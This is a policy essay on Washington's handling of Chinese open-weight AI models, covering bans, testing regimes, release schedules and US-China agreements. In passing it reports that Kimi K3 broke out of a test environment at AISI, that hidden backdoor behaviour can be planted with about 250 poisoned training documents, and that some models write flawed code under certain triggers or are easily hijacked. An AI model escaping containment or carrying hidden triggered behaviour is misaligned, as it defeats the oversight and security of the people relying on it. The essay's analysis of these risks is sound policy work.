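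Companies lobbied on both sides. Nvidia organised the Microsoft letter, which appeared on 24 July. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that Google and OpenAI at first stayed out, then signed that weekend. Anthropic did not sign, and David Sacks accused it of using safety concerns to defend its business. Nearly 200 start-ups sent the administration a separate letter saying that they depended on Chinese models because they could not afford frontier ones, according to CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank.

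OpenAI had signed the letter, but the Times reported that both it and Anthropic were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models. Dean Ball, who drafted the AI Action Plan and now works at OpenAI, wanted government guidance that would make Chinese open-weight models legally riskier to use.

On 27 July Amodei replied for Anthropic that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He asked instead for chip controls, action against distillation and mandatory testing. His reply doesn't strictly contradict the Times, since a company could oppose a ban on all open-weight models and still lobby against particular Chinese ones.

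### The August framework and the bills in Congress

An executive order in June directed officials to draw up a voluntary system for reviewing frontier models before release, which they showed to companies on 4 August. Under the version described in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the government gets 30 days to review a model before release, but only if the model is closed, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework excludes all open-weight models, Chinese and American, and states that nothing in it should restrict open models after release. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told the companies they might add open models later.

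The government therefore reviews only models that their developers can withdraw. The exclusion of other models hardly matters for Chinese ones, because a voluntary system would not bind Moonshot anyway. It matters more for American open-weight models, whose developers want to stay on good terms with Washington. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

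Congress has mostly tried to help American open models compete. On 1 September a House subcommittee passed the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which would have the Commerce Department remove barriers to the use of American open models (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, 2026). The department would also assess models from "foreign adversaries", including their safeguards and any help they could give with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and publish its findings. The bill would not ban anything. It went on to the full committee, and there seems to have been no further vote by early December.

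Two stricter proposals would limit the government's own use of Chinese models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes the China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, which would stop federal agencies from using these models or buying software that relies on them. A section of the Senate's draft defence bill would impose similar limits on the Defense Department and also cover models fine-tuned or distilled from Chinese ones. Both were still proposals in mid-October.

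In July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to blacklist some Chinese companies. By mid-October it had not blacklisted any over distillation. Its strongest measure of the autumn, the November rule on overseas data centres, restricted the computing power for future models but not the weights already published.

### What a ban on business use would stop

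A ban would work mainly by forcing American companies that host models for others to drop Kimi K3. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* points out that stopping people from downloading the file would be much harder. Blacklisting is poorly suited to this, because the Entity List controls what Americans sell to a company, not what they download from it. Axios still expects blacklisting to cut off American access in practice, perhaps because few businesses would want to depend on a blacklisted supplier.

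A ban would not stop criminals, as Amodei pointed out, and they could even rent the model from a host abroad. A ban is worth having only if it prevents enough other harm to outweigh what legitimate users lose.

The other harm is mostly to the software supply chain, the code and tools that other products are built on. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* collects the evidence. In 2025 CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50 per cent more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a request mentioned a subject such as Tibet or the Uyghurs, even if the subject was irrelevant to the task. In June 2026 the consultancy Booz Allen reported that three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government. CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times more likely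 to be hijacked than agents built on two leading American models.

Openness doesn't explain these weaknesses, since OpenAI's gpt-oss, which is also open-weight, resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model in CAISI's test. Chris McGuire made the same distinction when he told Rogin and Frankel that the problem with these models is "that they're Chinese".

Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology, told Semafor that safety depends on who owns and operates the server a model runs on. That is true of private data, which doesn't have to reach China if the server is in Ohio, but a model that writes flawed code will do so on any server. A model may also contain hidden instructions that make it misbehave only in certain conditions. Researchers at Anthropic and AISI showed that as few as 250 doctored training documents can plant such instructions. Nobody has publicly shown that China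 has done this, but checking a model for them is difficult and may be impossible. A rule requiring hosts to guarantee a Chinese model's security could therefore amount to a ban.

This evidence supports a narrow ban much better than a general one. Flawed code in a defence system or a water plant could do great damage, and the agencies that run such systems can afford another model. The case for a ban is weaker for start-ups. Suhail Doshi of the start-up Particle predicted that a ban would make hundreds of companies "instantly die". His estimate was surely meant to influence policy, but a ban would certainly raise their costs. It would also help the American companies that sell closed models, as Amodei acknowledged.

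Even a narrow ban would be hard to apply. Many models, including some of the largest American open releases of 2026, are modified versions of Chinese ones, so a government contractor may not know whether the software it sells contains such a model. The China FIREWALL Act would make exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. Agencies would need these exceptions if they ever had to use a Chinese model to investigate an attack, as Hugging Face did with one that did not refuse to help.

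### Testing before release

Several opponents of a ban would rather test every powerful model, wherever it comes from. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, told Rogin and Frankel that a federal agency should do the testing. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* details a version in which the government could block dangerous models and fine developers in proportion to their worldwide revenue. The rules would cover a model only if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations and its developer either earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research.

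The largest Chinese models, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, exceed the first threshold. A start-up in Beijing might fall below the second, although its weights would be as dangerous as a large company's. The United States can collect a fine only from a company that has property or customers within its reach.

Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests making access to the American market conditional on passing the tests, which would give some Chinese developers a reason to take part. In the earlier example, seven developers each had a 10 per cent chance of publishing the same harmful model, and the chance that at least one would publish was 52 per cent. If the prospect of losing American customers persuaded four of them not to publish, that chance would fall to 27 per cent. The other three could still publish, and the government could then only keep legitimate businesses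 from using the model. For foreign developers that ignore it, mandatory testing would therefore have the same effect as a ban on business use, though the decision would be based on better evidence.

Testing rules fully bind American developers, so they can stop the most dangerous weights from being released in the United States. Testing can also give warning of foreign releases. The British and American institutes published their joint test of Kimi K3 four days before its weights came out. If they had found that K3 could build complete exploits, they could not have stopped the release, but they could have warned software companies in advance.

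### Using the time before publication

The government can help defenders make better use of the months before a foreign equivalent appears. This help won't give them more time, because Moonshot's release date doesn't depend on how fast Americans fix their software.

Suppose that defenders have a closed American model, and attackers get nothing comparable until a rival publishes its weights. By Commey's formula, they would finish these shares of their work:

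| Time before publication | Defenders need about five months on average | Defenders need two weeks on average |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 19% | 88% |
| 3 months | 46% | Over 99% |
| 6 months | 71% | Over 99% |

The 30 days in the August framework would be plenty for a browser company but far too little for a hospital network. Defenders may not get all 30 days, because the government needs the time for its review, and Axios found it unclear which "trusted partners" would get early access.

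The table also shows a danger in promising to publish after a defenders' turn. If the rival is six months behind and the American developer publishes after three months, the slower defenders finish 46 per cent of their work instead of the 71 per cent they would finish in six. A developer that follows this policy should set its date by the progress of defenders and rivals, which nobody knows in advance.

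Foreign developers can also give notice before they publish weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. The US government could ask for such notice without banning anything or making concessions on chips.

### Releases on a schedule

The Manhattan Institute wants to reduce the demand for Chinese weights by supplying American ones. American developers release open models irregularly, so companies can't plan around the next one. The leading developers want Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate against security threats, including distillation. The institute proposes that, in exchange for this protection, developers would have to publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, after each version passed an independent risk evaluation.

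Under the trade, cooperation would help the leading developers tighten their defences together, so that distillers can't switch to another company's models. Regular releases would not stop China from publishing weights, but they would give businesses an alternative to Qwen and DeepSeek, which would reduce the supply-chain risk without a ban.

The institute admits that the models would have to be good enough to beat Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and of little use to anyone copying the developer's best work. It thinks a narrow range of models meets all three conditions. That range will move as Chinese models improve. If the best Chinese open model becomes dangerously good at hacking, an American model that beats it overall may have to be weaker at hacking to pass the evaluation, and developers have only rough ways to weaken a model at one skill.

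The schedule could also put pressure on the evaluators. A developer that has promised customers a release in March, and whose legal protection depends on it, will not want evaluators to find in February that the model is too dangerous. The trade is safe only if a developer whose model fails the evaluation is excused from the release and keeps its legal protection.

Companies may release more American open-weight models even without such a bargain. In early October the start-up Reflection AI released Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion weights. Nvidia, which has invested about $800 million in the company, was discussing closer involvement. Nvidia sells chips, so it gains when more people run their own models.

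### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Amodei wrote in July that testing would have to be global to be effective, which means China would have to take part. American and Chinese officials were already talking about misuse. In May, Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* on plans for a protocol to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models.

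When Xi visited Washington in September, the US and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports the same two agreements as the White House, which calls the technology "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. Before the summit, Bessent had mentioned uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to the news site Arab48.

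None of this deals with the publication of weights. The channel is better suited to accidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Kimi K3 also broke out of a test environment at AISI, though it did not try to breach other companies' websites. If a Chinese model escaped and attacked an American hospital, a quick call could stop Washington from mistaking the attack for one by Beijing.

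The dialogue could eventually lead to more. In November Bessent said it should help the two countries share good practices for testing advanced models and warn each other of serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that month, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this agreement.

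Trump has shown little interest in joint restrictions. After the September summit, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that it led China by at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

### Could they agree not to publish dangerous models?

An agreement limited to publishing weights would restrict both governments less than an agreement to slow AI development. Each could keep building models as capable as it liked and using them in secret, as long as its companies did not publish the weights of models with certain dangerous capabilities. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty rests partly on a similar bargain, in which the nuclear states promised not to transfer their weapons to others.

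Biology is the most promising subject for cooperation, because an engineered virus that a terrorist released in one country would soon reach the other. Amodei thinks limited cooperation may be possible for this reason. Neither government gains much from letting untrained strangers make such a virus, and a state that wants biological weapons doesn't need to publish a model to get them.

China and the United States have weaker common interests in hacking. Chinese banks and ministries run vulnerable software too, and criminals could attack them with a Chinese model as easily as with an American one. But both governments also hack for their own purposes. Charles Li of TeamT5 told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly views models' cyber abilities as strategic assets that warrant tighter export controls. A government with that view might willingly stop its companies from publishing models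 with those abilities, but it would not give up the abilities itself.

China would probably lose more from the agreement, because its companies rely more on open weights to win users and prestige. The United States would have to offer something in return. The obvious candidate is easier access to chips, but that would help China catch up. A limit on a few dangerous skills would hurt China less than a limit on every frontier model, so the United States could offer a smaller concession.

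Breaches would be easy to detect. Finding a secret training run might require inspectors in data centres, but anyone can download published weights and test them. Detection would come too late, though, so the checks would have to happen before publication. A state that discovers a hidden missile factory may have time to respond before the missiles are ready, but by the time it discovers dangerous weights online, other people have them.

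One possible check is a waiting period. Developers could offer a model only as a service for, say, 60 days before publishing the weights, so that both countries' institutes could test it. Beijing could learn which releases to expect through China's new requirement to register exports. But tests through a service are incomplete, as they were for K3. Testers can't fully assess what malicious fine-tuning would do to a model unless they can fine-tune it themselves, and few developers would give a rival government that access.

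The alternative is for each government to test its own country's models by agreed methods and share the results. Each would have to trust the other's reports. They would also have to share some of the tests, which would be difficult for cyber capabilities because the June executive order classifies the American process for measuring advanced ones. A biology test may be easier to agree on, although its questions could be dangerous to share. Neither method would catch a leak, and a government that wanted to break the agreement could leak weights deliberately and blame thieves.

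A breach is therefore likely eventually. Suppose twelve developers in the two countries could build a dangerous model, and each has a 1 per cent chance per year of letting its weights out. The chance of at least one breach is about 11 per cent in the first year and 45 per cent over five years. On average, though, the first breach would come after more than eight years, compared with the current lag of six or seven months. An agreement that is likely to fail eventually could still give vaccine developers the years they need.

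That calculation keeps the number of developers at twelve, which is unrealistic over such a long period. If the computing power needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, training the same model will take about a sixty-fourth as much after four years. Companies in countries outside the agreement could then build and publish it, so Washington and Beijing would need to bring other governments in well before then.
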